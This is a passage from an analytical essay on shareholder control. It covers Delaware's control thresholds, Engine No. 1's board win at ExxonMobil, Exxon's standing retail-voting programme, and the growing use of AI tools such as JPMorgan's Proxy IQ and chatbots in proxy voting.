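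*How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) surveys statutes in its second part, and the results suggest that SB 21's one-third threshold is unusual. Laws on utilities and banks generally presume control at 25 per cent. Federal bank regulators go lower when a holder combines its votes with other sources of influence. Delaware's takeover law presumes control at 20 per cent. A holder can rebut that presumption with evidence that it lacks control, but SB 21 does not let a plaintiff use evidence to show that a 30 per cent holder has control, unless the holder has a right to choose most of the board.

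Aggarwal and Eldar (2026) made a different objection in *Disproportionate Influence*. They argued that activist funds and founders who run their companies both dominate boards through influence that exceeds their ownership, and that the law is wrong to ask whether they have "control". In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance*, they criticised the one-third line for missing many founders whose influence far exceeds their votes. They also pointed to another recent change in Delaware law, which lets boards sign over important powers to a shareholder by contract.

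Aggarwal and Eldar proposed that judges look more closely at any board decision made under the influence of such a shareholder. The shareholder would owe no legal duties to the other owners, and boards could avoid the closer review by following clear approval procedures. The two accepted that a flexible test would produce some unpredictable results and some mistakes by judges. The test's greatest weakness is that "disproportionate" has no obvious measure. By Leech's figures, Sun Life's largest holder had far more power than its 22 per cent suggested, simply because the other shares were scattered, and it could win votes without anyone admiring it.

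### The case for a fixed line

A shareholder who negotiates with a board wants to know beforehand whether a judge may later call it a controller. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) draws on interviews with ten leading company lawyers, who described this as a growing worry among investment funds with minority stakes. Its leading example is Pershing Square, a fund that owned 14.2 per cent of Canadian Pacific Railway when its campaign drove out the chief executive and five directors in 2012. The fund won by persuading other shareholders, and Bishop, Grace and Nili argue that persuasion should not make a shareholder responsible for the company in the way a controller is. A fixed line between influence and control would let investors plan around it.

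Bishop and colleagues acknowledged that a holder with less than one third of the votes and no right to choose the board escapes the definition, however much practical control it has. They left open whether the one-third threshold catches too few people or too many, and thought the law might make some newer forms of control by contract harder to deal with.

Other critics had attacked the reasoning behind the Tesla ruling. Pollman and Will (2025) argued that transaction-specific control had entered Delaware law through a chain of decisions citing one another, and that the state should drop it. Bainbridge, in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, warned that if judges kept widening the definition of a controller, it could come to include someone with no shares.

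Bainbridge's extreme case matches what Means found at the Pennsylvania Railroad, where people who owned almost nothing chose the board year after year. It is more persuasive as an objection to a legal rule, because directors and officers already owe duties to the company through their jobs, so the law can hold them to account without calling them controlling shareholders. A legislature deciding who bears a shareholder's liability may reasonably set the threshold high, but that threshold is then a poor guide to how many votes a person needs to run a company.

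### The share Musk said he wanted

In January 2024, two weeks before McCormick's ruling, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in artificial intelligence and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes. He said that share would make him influential but still allow others to overturn him. He added that otherwise he would prefer to build products outside Tesla, using the company's dependence on him to ask for more votes.

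Musk held about 13 per cent at the time, having sold shares to pay for Twitter. The Supreme Court restored his options on about 304 million shares, which Tornetta's lawyers had estimated would dilute the other owners by roughly 8 per cent. On those figures, exercising all the options would raise a 13 per cent stake to about 20 per cent. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders also approved a new award that could raise his stake to about 25 per cent or more if the company meets much higher targets.

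The stake Musk asked for would be below Delaware's floor if Tesla were still a Delaware company. To outvote a 25 per cent holder at 80 per cent turnout, opponents would need 73 per cent of the other votes. In the 2018 vote on Musk's pay, 27 per cent of the other votes went against him.

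## ExxonMobil: a 0.02 per cent holder wins board seats, and managers collect standing votes from small holders

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three of the twelve seats on its board. Musk's percentage stake in Tesla was about a thousand times larger. Exxon's managers had fought the fund's candidates, and four years later they began to collect votes from shareholders who rarely voted. Individuals can now give the company a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board at every future meeting.

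### Who voted for Engine No. 1's candidates

The fund's own shares made almost no difference. At a turnout of 70 per cent, it needed 49.99 per cent of everyone else's votes for a majority, while a challenger with no shares would have needed 50 per cent. By Leech's formula, the fund's degree of control was about 50.1 per cent, in practice an even chance. *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, described the stake as low for a successful proxy fight.

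Most of the votes that can be traced came from large institutions. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the biggest managers of index funds, which buy the shares in a market index and hold them for millions of clients. Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* put BlackRock's stake at 6.7 per cent and the other two at 13.9 per cent together. All three appear to have split their votes between Engine No. 1's candidates and the company's, and none backed the whole rival slate.

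| Holder | Stake in Exxon | Engine No. 1 candidates it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Engine No. 1 | 0.02% | All four |
| BlackRock | 6.7% | Gregory Goff, Kaisa Hietala and Alexander Karsner |
| Vanguard | About 8% | Goff and Hietala |
| State Street | Between 5 and 6% | At least two |

Vanguard alone had 349 million shares, roughly 400 times as many as the fund that started the contest. Goff, Hietala and Karsner all won, Karsner without Vanguard's votes. His margin was probably narrow, because Institutional Investor's *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats in Historic Vote on Sustainability*, written just after the meeting, could report only two victories. The fourth candidate, whom neither BlackRock nor Vanguard supported, lost.

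Public pension funds had declared their support earlier, including California's two big funds, one for teachers and one for other public employees, and the New York State fund. The Church Commissioners for England and the British asset manager Legal & General joined them. Two proxy advisers, firms that recommend to investors how to vote, backed some of Engine No. 1's candidates. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) backed three and Glass Lewis two.

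The three index-fund managers could not have decided the election alone. If winning a seat took about half of the votes cast and turnout was 70 per cent, a candidate needed 35 per cent of all the shares, and the three managers together held 20.6 per cent. A candidate backed by all three still needed 29 per cent of the other votes cast, compared with 71 per cent for a candidate backed by none of them. The real threshold may have differed somewhat, because the seats went to the twelve candidates with the most votes.

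These investors needed little persuading that something was wrong. In 2017 a proposal that Exxon report on the effects of climate policy won 62.1 per cent of the vote. BlackRock and Vanguard both supported it, and Vanguard had never before voted against a management to require such disclosure, according to the NYU Stern case study *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). In 2020 BlackRock and the Californian teachers' fund voted against some of Exxon's nominees. The following year BlackRock thought that Exxon's plans for a low-carbon economy were insufficient and that its directors lacked experience in the energy industry, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Engine No. 1 found and nominated four people with such experience.

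### Who paid, and who gained

The campaign lasted about six months, and the two sides together spent tens of millions of dollars. They sent shareholders more than 250 communications, according to the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), a pension fund's later lawsuit against Exxon's directors.

Engine No. 1 could hardly have recovered its costs through its own shares. Because it held only 0.02 per cent of Exxon, the company had to become 50 billion dollars more valuable for the fund to break even on each 10 million dollars it spent. The same rise would have brought the clients of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street more than 10 billion dollars, and those managers did not have to pay for the campaign. The fund presumably expected to gain in another way, such as by building a reputation that would attract clients.

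Exxon made an agreement with D.E. Shaw, a hedge fund that also wanted a change of strategy, and used it to press Engine No. 1 to give up. According to an account reprinted in Shareholder Forum's *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge* (2021), Engine No. 1 worried for a while that it would lose its big supporters. In the last days before the meeting, Exxon also offered to add directors of the kind Engine No. 1 wanted. Such concessions usually lead to a settlement, but Engine No. 1 won its seats in a vote, with a stake far smaller than those of better-known activists such as Pershing Square.

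One famous success can't show how often tiny holders succeed. People remember the Exxon vote partly because the result surprised them, and holders of 0.02 per cent who could not interest the large funds probably never reached a ballot.

### Three seats were not control

By Means's test, control of Exxon required seven seats. Engine No. 1 proposed only four candidates, and three won, which left nine seats with the incumbents' side. The fund could not freely choose even those three, because each needed support from institutions that judged the candidates one by one.

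Those institutions had no lasting arrangement with the fund. Once the meeting was over, Engine No. 1 again had 0.02 per cent of the votes, and any further demand would have needed a new campaign. Rockefeller, by contrast, kept his 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana whether or not his allies stayed.

The board also kept opposing activists after the new directors joined. In 2024 Exxon sued two shareholders, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their proposal for emissions targets off the ballot, and they withdrew it. Hietala and Karsner were on the board when Exxon set up its standing-vote programme in 2025, and the City of Hollywood fund named them as defendants along with the other directors. At the 2026 meeting the two stood on the board's slate and each received about 98 per cent of the votes cast. Goff had left by then.

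The episode is therefore good evidence that a very small holder can influence one decision, but it isn't evidence of working control. Three directors can't outvote the other nine, but they can argue, ask for information and persuade, so the episode may still have changed the company's strategy.

### What the large funds do with their votes

The Exxon contest fits both Cheffins's view that large institutions seldom challenge managers and Bebchuk's view that these institutions' votes have become concentrated. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had the votes to change the board and used them, but only after a fund with a four-hundredth of Vanguard's holding had found the candidates, paid the lawyers and made the case.

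A challenger at the Pennsylvania Railroad would have had to reach tens of thousands of small owners by post. At Exxon, three holders had 20.6 per cent, and each has staff to hear arguments about votes. A challenger with almost no shares can win by convincing a few such intermediaries, because their votes replace the large stake that Rockefeller had to own himself.

So the challenger can win only what the intermediaries already find acceptable. Engine No. 1 set the agenda by putting four candidates to a vote, but the funds decided which of them deserved seats. How much a challenger can achieve by setting the agenda depends on how close the large holders already are to agreeing with it, and at Exxon they had been moving that way since 2017.

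### Exxon's standing-vote programme

Individuals owned about 40 per cent of Exxon's shares in 2021, and Skadden noted that such holders usually support management. But Exxon wrote in a September 2025 letter to the SEC, which the City of Hollywood fund attached to its complaint, that individuals held nearly 40 per cent of its shares and had voted only a quarter of them at the last meeting. That is slightly below the rate in Broadridge's records for individual investors generally.

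By Exxon's figures, individuals cast votes worth less than 10 per cent of the company and left nearly 30 per cent unused. The unused votes outnumbered those of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2021. Exxon had reason to expect that many of them would support the board if cast, since about 90 per cent of the individuals who voted over the previous five years had followed all its recommendations.

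The Retail Voting Programme turns such votes into a bloc in several steps.

- Exxon writes to individual shareholders, through their banks and brokers where necessary, with a link or a code that leads to a website.
- The shareholder chooses between two standing instructions. One covers all matters. The other leaves out contested board elections and any merger, acquisition or sale that needs shareholders' approval.
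- Each year, on the day Exxon files its final proxy statement, a processing company casts the enrolled shares as the board recommends. It does this before the statement goes out to shareholders.
- Enrolled shareholders still receive the documents and can override the automatic vote on any item by voting themselves.
- They receive a yearly reminder and can leave at any time, but leaving after the statement has come out affects only later meetings.

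People who chose "all matters" get an extra reminder before a contested election or a major transaction. Professional investment advisers who vote for clients cannot enrol.

The programme is free and spares shareholders reading that rational apathy would lead them to skip anyway. Someone who trusts the board can now set up standing votes in its favour in a few minutes. Exxon argued that professional investors could already choose among standing voting policies and that nobody had designed one mainly for individuals.

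### The regulator's answer

Federal rules limit a proxy to a single meeting, and for annual meetings it has to be the next one. Exxon proposed to treat a shareholder who received a reminder and did nothing as having renewed the standing instruction. On that reading, the company gets a new proxy each year without the shareholder having to act.

Exxon's letter is dated 15 September 2025, and the SEC's staff replied the same day that they would not recommend enforcement action under the two rules. They relied on Exxon's promises to send reminders, let holders leave at no charge and let them override their standing votes. The staff expressed no legal conclusion on Exxon's questions and no view on the rest of the proxy rules. Such a letter states only what the staff intend to do, and a court hearing a shareholder's complaint can still find a violation.

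The City of Hollywood fund treated the same-day answer as a sign of haste. Exxon replied in its *Comment on New York City Comptroller's Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026) that it had worked with the SEC for several years, under two administrations. Exxon is more convincing on this point, because its formal letter already mentioned programme materials it had given SEC staff to review. But private discussions with a regulator do not replace public comment, and outside investors learned of the plan only when it was ready.

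### Objections and the company's defence

The City of Hollywood fund argued that a proxy should rest on fresh information. Someone who enrols in 2025 authorises votes on proposals not yet written and candidates not yet named, which the fund called a "blank check". Each automatic vote also affects other shareholders by offsetting the vote of one who has read the documents. The ordinary rules require the company to obtain consent each year, but under the programme consent lasts until the shareholder withdraws it. Seward & Kissel, a law firm that expected other companies to copy the idea, doubted in *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* that choosing through inaction is the same as taking part in a vote.

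The right to override only partly answers this objection. It protects a shareholder who notices a disagreement, but people who join a scheme to avoid reading proxy documents are the least likely to notice one. Still, three-quarters of individuals' shares were going unvoted, so most of these people would be unlikely to cast a careful vote without the scheme, and an owner may reasonably prefer a delegated vote to none.

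The programme's lack of any alternative to voting with the board is harder to defend. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension fund investments, put a proposal on the 2026 ballot asking for other options, such as standing instructions from independent sources or a general policy of voting against management. In *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, Levine (2026) complained that Exxon offered convenience only to shareholders willing to "robo-vote" with the board.

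Exxon answered that it could not legally help shareholders vote against the board's recommendations, because this would breach the rules on soliciting votes and the directors' duties to the company. Levine pointed out that Exxon does something similar every year when it mails a proxy card with boxes for and against each proposal. He also asked why Exxon had not used the SEC's procedure for excluding a proposal that would make a company break the law. Exxon said it had included the proposal because there was no precedent.

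Levine's proxy card example is a strong reply to the claim that offering a contrary option is unlawful in itself. A standing policy of voting against management is somewhat different, because the company would have to recruit permanent opponents of its own board. But that objection does not rule out milder choices, such as following an independent adviser. Levine was not neutral, since his office had filed the proposal, but Exxon had at least as much at stake.

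The legal dispute is still open. The City of Hollywood fund sued in New Jersey in October 2025, and a pension fund for police officers and firefighters in Boca Raton, Florida, followed in December. Exxon asked the judge in the Boca Raton case to wait for a ruling in the earlier one. In a February 2026 brief, the Boca Raton fund's law firm, BFA (2026), accused the company of trying to delay the case until after the spring vote. Jarvis (2026), in *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*, reported that a federal judge transferred a police pension fund's case to Texas on 25 August because its connection to New Jersey was too weak.

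### Compared with the proxy committee of 1929

A shareholder who enrols in Exxon's programme and then ignores every letter gives the board their votes each year until the shares are sold, whereas the Pennsylvania Railroad's proxy committee had to collect its votes again every year and got none from shareholders who ignored the card.

In other ways the managers of 1929 had more freedom, because Exxon can cast enrolled votes only in line with its published recommendations. An enrolled shareholder can also reverse the vote on a single item without changing the others. A challenger can still win over enrolled shareholders, much as Rockefeller won over people who had signed the board's cards in earlier years, but has to get them to act before the automatic vote becomes final.

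The programme is also much smaller so far. Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter 'Self-Interested' Voting Program* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 shareholders with more than 3 per cent of the shares had enrolled by 1 March 2026. That is roughly 1,200 shares each on average, so the early members were not especially small investors.

### The 2026 annual meeting

Exxon held its first annual meeting under the programme on 27 May 2026. The board's twelve nominees ran unopposed and won an average of 97.7 per cent of the votes. ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) put attendance at 87.8 per cent of the shares. About 480 million of those shares belonged to people who had not instructed their brokers, so the brokers could vote them only on the routine choice of auditors. Without them, turnout in the board election was about 76 per cent.

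The board faced more serious tests on two other items. It asked shareholders to approve moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, and it opposed Levine's proposal to widen the programme.

| Item | For | Against | Difference in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Texas | 71.2% | 28.8% | 1,320 million |
| More options in the voting programme | 23.5% | 76.5% | 1,595 million |

Three per cent of Exxon's shares is about 124 million, less than a tenth of either difference. If that many enrolled shares had all counted for Texas, removing them would have lowered support from 71.2 per cent to 70. The board therefore did not need the programme to win, although its count does not separate the automatic votes from the others. It also won despite opposition from ISS and Glass Lewis, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*.

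The board recommended voting against Levine's proposal to give enrolled shareholders more choice, so every enrolled share counted against it unless its owner intervened. Leaving those shares out would have raised support only from 23.5 to about 24.6 per cent.

Levine saw the Texas move and the programme as parts of one plan. He argued that Texas law would let Exxon's board later require shareholders to own 1 million dollars' worth of stock before submitting a proposal, or 3 per cent of the company before suing on its behalf. Exxon denied that the move and the programme were connected and said it had no plans to raise the thresholds for lawsuits. The published record does not show whether the board designed them together. But a shareholder worried about either would have reason to consider both, because a board that can rely on more votes and faces fewer proposals is harder to remove.

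### How large the bloc would have to grow

The programme would matter more if far more people joined. Suppose that holders of 70 per cent of the shares cast their own votes, and that holders of the other 30 per cent, roughly the portion that individuals left unvoted, either do nothing or enrol. The table shows the fraction of the self-cast votes that a challenger would need to win a contested seat. The last column assumes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all back the challenger with the 20.6 per cent they held in 2021.

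| Shares in the programme | Needed from all other votes | Needed from the rest if the three managers back the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 29% |
| 3% | 52% | 32% |
| 10% | 57% | 39% |
| 20% | 64% | 49% |
| 30% | 71% | 60% |

At its size in March 2026, the programme raises a challenger's target by about 2 or 3 percentage points, enough to decide only a close contest. The vote on Karsner's seat in 2021 may have been that close. If enrolled votes reached 20 per cent, they would almost cancel out the three managers' support, and a fund like Engine No. 1 would need about half of the remaining votes, as it would without that support.

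These figures overstate the effect on board elections, because some members chose the instruction that excludes contested elections, and others would override theirs in a bitter public fight. The figures also assume that no one who enrols would otherwise have voted. Some members no doubt already voted with the board, so their enrolment adds little to its total. Exxon has not had a contested election since the programme began, so it is unknown how many members would remember to override their instructions in one. Other companies may provide the first test. According to Mondaq's *Implementation by Other Companies of the Retail Investor Voting Program*, any company can adopt the same design, which Exxon developed with Broadridge and the law firm Davis Polk.

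## JPMorgan's AI voting system: many votes, one source of advice

The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis affect votes at thousands of companies without needing to own shares in them. Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen cite estimates that the two firms have about 90 per cent of the market for voting advice (*Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*). In 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business, one of the largest in the world, stopped using them for American votes and turned to its own AI system.

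Each adviser publishes guidelines every year and uses them to recommend a vote for or against each item on a company's ballot. The advisers also offer to manage clients' votes. A large manager may face tens of thousands of proposals a year, and few can afford to study them all. Board Agenda reported that Paul Rose, a law professor, told a committee of the House of Representatives that some investors were "robovoting", or following the recommendations mechanically. Investors who do this form a bloc, even if they have never spoken to one another.

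### How many votes a recommendation moves

The simplest way to measure an adviser's influence is to compare support for the proposals it backed with support for those it opposed. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, examined 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, nearly all of which the companies' managers opposed. Average support ranged from 34 to 40 per cent across the groups of proposals that ISS backed and from 9 to 13 per cent across the groups it opposed.

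That gap of roughly 25 points overstates ISS's influence if ISS tends to back proposals that shareholders would have supported anyway. Jen Sisson, who heads an international association for corporate governance, raised this objection in a letter to the House committee. She argued that clients ask the advisers to flag certain issues, so the advice may follow the clients' views.

A 2016 study by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen separated the effect of ISS's advice from the merits of the companies. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked harder at executive pay in companies whose shareholder returns fell below a cut-off. Companies just below the cut-off differed little from those just above it, but ISS was more likely to recommend votes against their pay plans. By comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation lowered support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

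In 2010, Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan found a much smaller effect in uncontested elections of directors. They estimated that an ISS recommendation moved 6 to 10 per cent of the votes, after allowing for other facts about the companies and directors that matter to investors.

Malenko and Shen's design better separates influence from agreement, but its result applies only to companies near the cut-off, where many investors may have had no strong opinion. Choi and his co-authors studied a more routine kind of vote, but they could adjust only for the facts they had measured. Neither figure is recent, and neither shows whether investors obeyed the advice or found its reasons persuasive.

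A recommendation that moves 25 per cent of the votes cast has the same effect as a shareholder who casts a quarter of them. The side that ISS favours then needs a third of the remaining votes to win. If the recommendation moves 6 to 10 per cent, that side needs between 44 and 47 per cent of the rest.

Even the higher figure does not give ISS working control of a company. ISS can only respond to what other people put on the ballot, and it has no directors to install. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) found that the results of close votes matched ISS's recommendation only 28 per cent of the time. This understates ISS's influence, because a sample of close votes leaves out every proposal that its support carried well past 50 per cent. Bakker and colleagues also had to infer ISS's recommendations from funds' voting records, because ISS no longer sells its recommendation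 data to academics.

Companies have good reason to try to influence the advice. Both advisers sell consulting to companies on whose ballots they make recommendations. Neither names its clients, so Lee and Souther looked at companies that disclosed hiring any governance consultant, and asked an AI model to apply ISS's published guidelines to each proposal. ISS opposed a proposal that the model favoured in 19.9 per cent of cases at these companies and 12.3 per cent elsewhere. Lee and Souther warned that such companies may also lobby in other ways, so the consultants may not explain the gap. ISS also has room for discretion. The share of its guidelines that call for case-by-case judgment rose from about 15 per cent in 2010 to nearly 45 per cent in 2021.

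### What Proxy IQ does

JPMorgan's decision became public on 7 January 2026 through an internal memo. *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) put the business's assets at more than $7 trillion. The memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, described Proxy IQ as an AI tool that collects and analyses the bank's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

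According to Braswell, in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, the system also manages the voting and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose each fund's investments. Formally, people still decide how to vote. The managers use the system's output to guide their votes, and Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues describe an in-house team that makes the decisions with the help of AI. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Investment Stewardship* page says that the firm votes on its "reasonable judgment" of clients' long-term interests and has written guidelines for each region.

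The advice changed less than the headlines suggested. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reported that JPMorgan had already removed the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems. The new step also ended the bank's use of their vote-management services.

If portfolio managers nearly always accept Proxy IQ's recommendations, the people who choose its data and criteria in effect cast the votes, but if managers often overrule it, the system is closer to a research tool. JPMorgan does not appear to have published how often managers depart from the recommendations, or any results from the system's first voting season. In August 2026 its stewardship page still gave engagement statistics for 2025.

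Market-wide totals are unlikely to show the system's effect. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 50 American asset managers backed 95.6 per cent of management's resolutions on average in 2025, so most votes would be the same whoever gave the advice. Randall reported that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9 per cent in 2026, but that figure covers all investors, and fewer proposals reached a vote. Mutual funds report their votes to the SEC, so researchers will be able to compare how JPMorgan's funds voted before and after the change.

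Torrenzano warned that JPMorgan might be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself. This is true inside the bank, where one system now advises on all of its American votes. But ISS's influence came from advising many investors, and Proxy IQ advises only JPMorgan. A manager that leaves ISS for its own system removes its votes from the ISS bloc but doesn't gain anyone else's.

### Other managers and the executive order

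Wells Fargo also cut its ties with ISS. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues report that it now votes through an internal platform that runs on Broadridge technology. BlackRock has not publicly dropped the advisers, but in 2025 it announced it was splitting its voting staff into two teams.

President Trump added to the pressure on 11 December 2025 by signing an executive order on proxy advisers. It told the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to consider revising their rules on the advisers and to enforce the laws against fraud in the advisers' recommendations. It also told regulators to assess whether investment managers breach their duties to clients by following the advisers on matters such as diversity and the environment. The order allows the Labor Secretary to treat the advisers as fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) when they advise pension plans, according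 to Winston Taylor's *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (2026).

The advisers are changing too. Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting guidelines in 2027 and tailor its recommendations to each client. ISS moved several environmental and social topics from general support to case-by-case judgment for 2026. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues expect all this to make votes less uniform and harder to predict. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* suggests that AI could let funds under the same manager follow different policies and vote on opposite sides.

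### AI representatives for small shareholders

Proxy IQ serves a manager who votes on behalf of millions of clients. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, proposed giving each client an AI representative instead. The representative would be a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text, like those behind chatbots) that had learned the client's views.

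The fund would ask its investors about their backgrounds and opinions, in multiple-choice and open questions, and would update the answers over time. For each proposal, the model would estimate the probability that each investor would support it, and the fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of the fund. Suppose three investors own 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a fund, and the model puts their chances of supporting a proposal at 90, 40 and 20 per cent. The estimated support is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 61 per cent.

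Investors would get a notice of each decision with the reasons for it, and could correct the representative when it misread them. Fulay and colleagues left open whether the fund would divide its votes 61 to 39 or cast all of them with the majority. The choice matters a great deal if the model makes mistakes. If a fund owns 5 per cent of a company and the model estimates 52 per cent support when the true figure is 49, the error moves 0.15 per cent of the company's votes to the wrong side under divided voting, and the whole 5 per cent under majority voting.

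Fulay and colleagues relied on earlier studies rather than testing the idea on shareholders. These found that language models could predict people's votes on new policy statements from their previous votes, and that long interviews made the predictions more accurate. Some of this research also found that models predict the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities. None of it shows that a model can predict how a particular investor would vote on, say, a pay plan they have never thought about.

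They also hoped that a representative could eventually vote as the investor would with more time and knowledge. That would give the model more influence, because nobody could check its answer against a vote the investor had cast. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model voted on policies for people with written profiles. In some runs it acted as a delegate, who follows a person's stated wishes, and in others as a trustee, who judges their interests. The vote it cast for the same person could change between the two roles. The researchers also asked the model for its own view of each policy, as a baseline for seeing whether its votes for other people drift towards its own opinion.

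### Would representatives raise turnout?

Simpler schemes have failed to raise turnout. Several large managers let investors choose a voting policy from a short menu, but only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay and colleagues argued that AI could represent passive investors consistently. Explanations of the votes might make some of these investors more interested.

The argument is weaker for the fund investors at the centre of the proposal, because their managers already vote most of the shares. An AI representative would mainly transfer those votes from the manager to the client. The unused votes belong largely to people who own shares directly, so representatives would raise turnout most by voting on their behalf.

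Getting people to enrol is another obstacle. Hardly any Vanguard investors chose from its menu, even though that takes less effort than teaching a representative their opinions. Exxon's programme attracted holders of more than 3 per cent of its shares within months, but it asked them for only one choice. A company or broker could avoid this problem by enrolling people automatically, but it would then be voting on behalf of people who had never expressed a view.

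Fulay and colleagues also warned of "unintended algorithmic convergence", in which many representatives vote alike because of how the AI works rather than because their owners agree. They compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs worsened a fall in the stock market by following one another. They also feared that people who delegate every vote might gradually lose the ability to judge the issues, and so to notice a representative's mistakes.

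### Do AI systems recommend the same votes?

Lee and Souther ran their main test on Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. They gave it the text of each shareholder proposal, the sponsor's argument and the board's reply, and asked it to vote for or against. For 4,566 of the proposals, they also tested it with the matching ISS guideline. They then repeated both tests with Qwen3, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table also shows results for a rule of voting for every proposal.

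| | Proposals backed, text only | Matched ISS, text only | Proposals backed, with ISS guideline | Matched ISS, with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 87% | 72% | 85% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 32% | 66% | 66% |
| Always "for" | 100% | 74% | 100% | 80% |

The Llama figures with the guideline come from a version of the prompt that told the model to follow it strictly. Under the main prompt, Llama matched ISS's advice 75 per cent of the time, and Lee and Souther concluded that AI could effectively replicate that advice. Their claim looks too strong, because ISS backed most of these proposals, and always voting "for" would have matched its advice more often than either model did.

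The two models differed far more from each other than Llama differed from ISS. On the text alone, Llama backed 4,504 of the 5,185 proposals and Qwen3 backed only 406, so they must have disagreed on at least 79 per cent of them. When both were given the guideline, the numbers they backed were close enough that they could have agreed on as many as 81 per cent, though the totals don't show how often they did. But the shared rules brought the models' advice closer together, which suggests that a bloc of AI votes could form around a common policy even if investors used different models.

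Investors who use the same model with the same instructions, by contrast, can all end up casting the same vote. Lee and Souther turned off the random element in Llama's answers, so an identical question always produced an identical vote.

Ordinary chatbots are less consistent. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati of the communications consultancy Kekst CNC asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to advise on contested board elections from 2023 to 2025, nearly 50 in all (Kekst CNC 2026). On average the chatbots backed the company's full slate in 37 per cent of contests, against 56 per cent for ISS. Gemini did so in 23 per cent and Perplexity in 41. The researchers asked identical questions at different times and places, and in 38 per cent of contests a single chatbot changed its vote at least once.

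These contests were already over, so a chatbot that searched the web could have read about the result. Kekst CNC also sells advice on proxy fights, so it has an interest in presenting AI as something companies must learn to influence. Even so, this instability would be hard to produce by accident, and it makes users of the same chatbot less likely to vote as a bloc in a close contest.

The chatbots' sources are a stronger reason to expect convergence. More than half of their answers cited the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor, so an investor who replaces an adviser with a chatbot may still get much of the adviser's opinion. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources, while leading newspapers and business publications made up 6 per cent. Estin and colleagues suggested testing whether companies and activists should issue more releases to influence the advice.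 A campaigner who influenced it this way could reach many voters through one channel, without sending each of them a letter, as Rockefeller had to.

Evidence from outside company law suggests that AI voters tend to side with existing majorities. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes a test by Capponi and co-authors in which AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. The agents' votes agreed closely with the actual results. Such agents would rarely overturn a result, but they could add a large block of votes to the winning side.

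The goal that designers give an AI adviser also affects its advice. Bakker and colleagues trained a set of machine-learning models on past proposals to predict how a company's share price would react if a proposal passed or failed, and recommended whichever outcome had the higher predicted price reaction. Their system was less favourable to shareholder proposals than ISS, while Llama, given only the text, was more favourable than ISS. They reported that share prices did about 1 percentage point better around close votes when the result matched their system's advice. They called the system a benchmark for maximising a company's value, since shareholders may also want other things.

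### When passive owners vote through AI

Suppose holders of 60 per cent of a company's shares vote for themselves, including one person whose 20 per cent gives working control. That person needs a quarter of the other votes cast to win. If AI tools bring in another 30 per cent of the shares, and these votes reflect their owners' separate opinions, the person needs 36 per cent of the other votes. The extra votes make a small bloc easier to beat, as at Standard Oil.

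The result changes if the AI votes lean one way. The next table leaves out the 20 per cent holder and shows how much of the 60 per cent a side needs for each split of the 30 per cent.

| AI votes for and against a side | Needed from people who vote for themselves |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% |
| 60–40 | 45% |
| 70–30 | 40% |
| 90–10 | 30% |
| 100–0 | 25% |

If all the AI votes go the same way, whoever decides their direction controls as many votes as a 30 per cent shareholder, without owning a share. Even a 60–40 split has the same net effect as a 6 per cent stake. Exxon's programme can also create such a bloc, but everyone knows that it votes with the board. A bias from a model's training or sources might go unnoticed for years.

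If nobody controls which way the AI's advice leans, the lean works like the common swings in the Sun Life calculation and gives no one lasting power. To gain control from it, someone would have to be able to set its direction repeatedly. The company that supplies the model could do this, and so could the author of a voting policy that many investors adopt. A campaigner who put out a flood of press releases would have to influence the model's advice anew each time.

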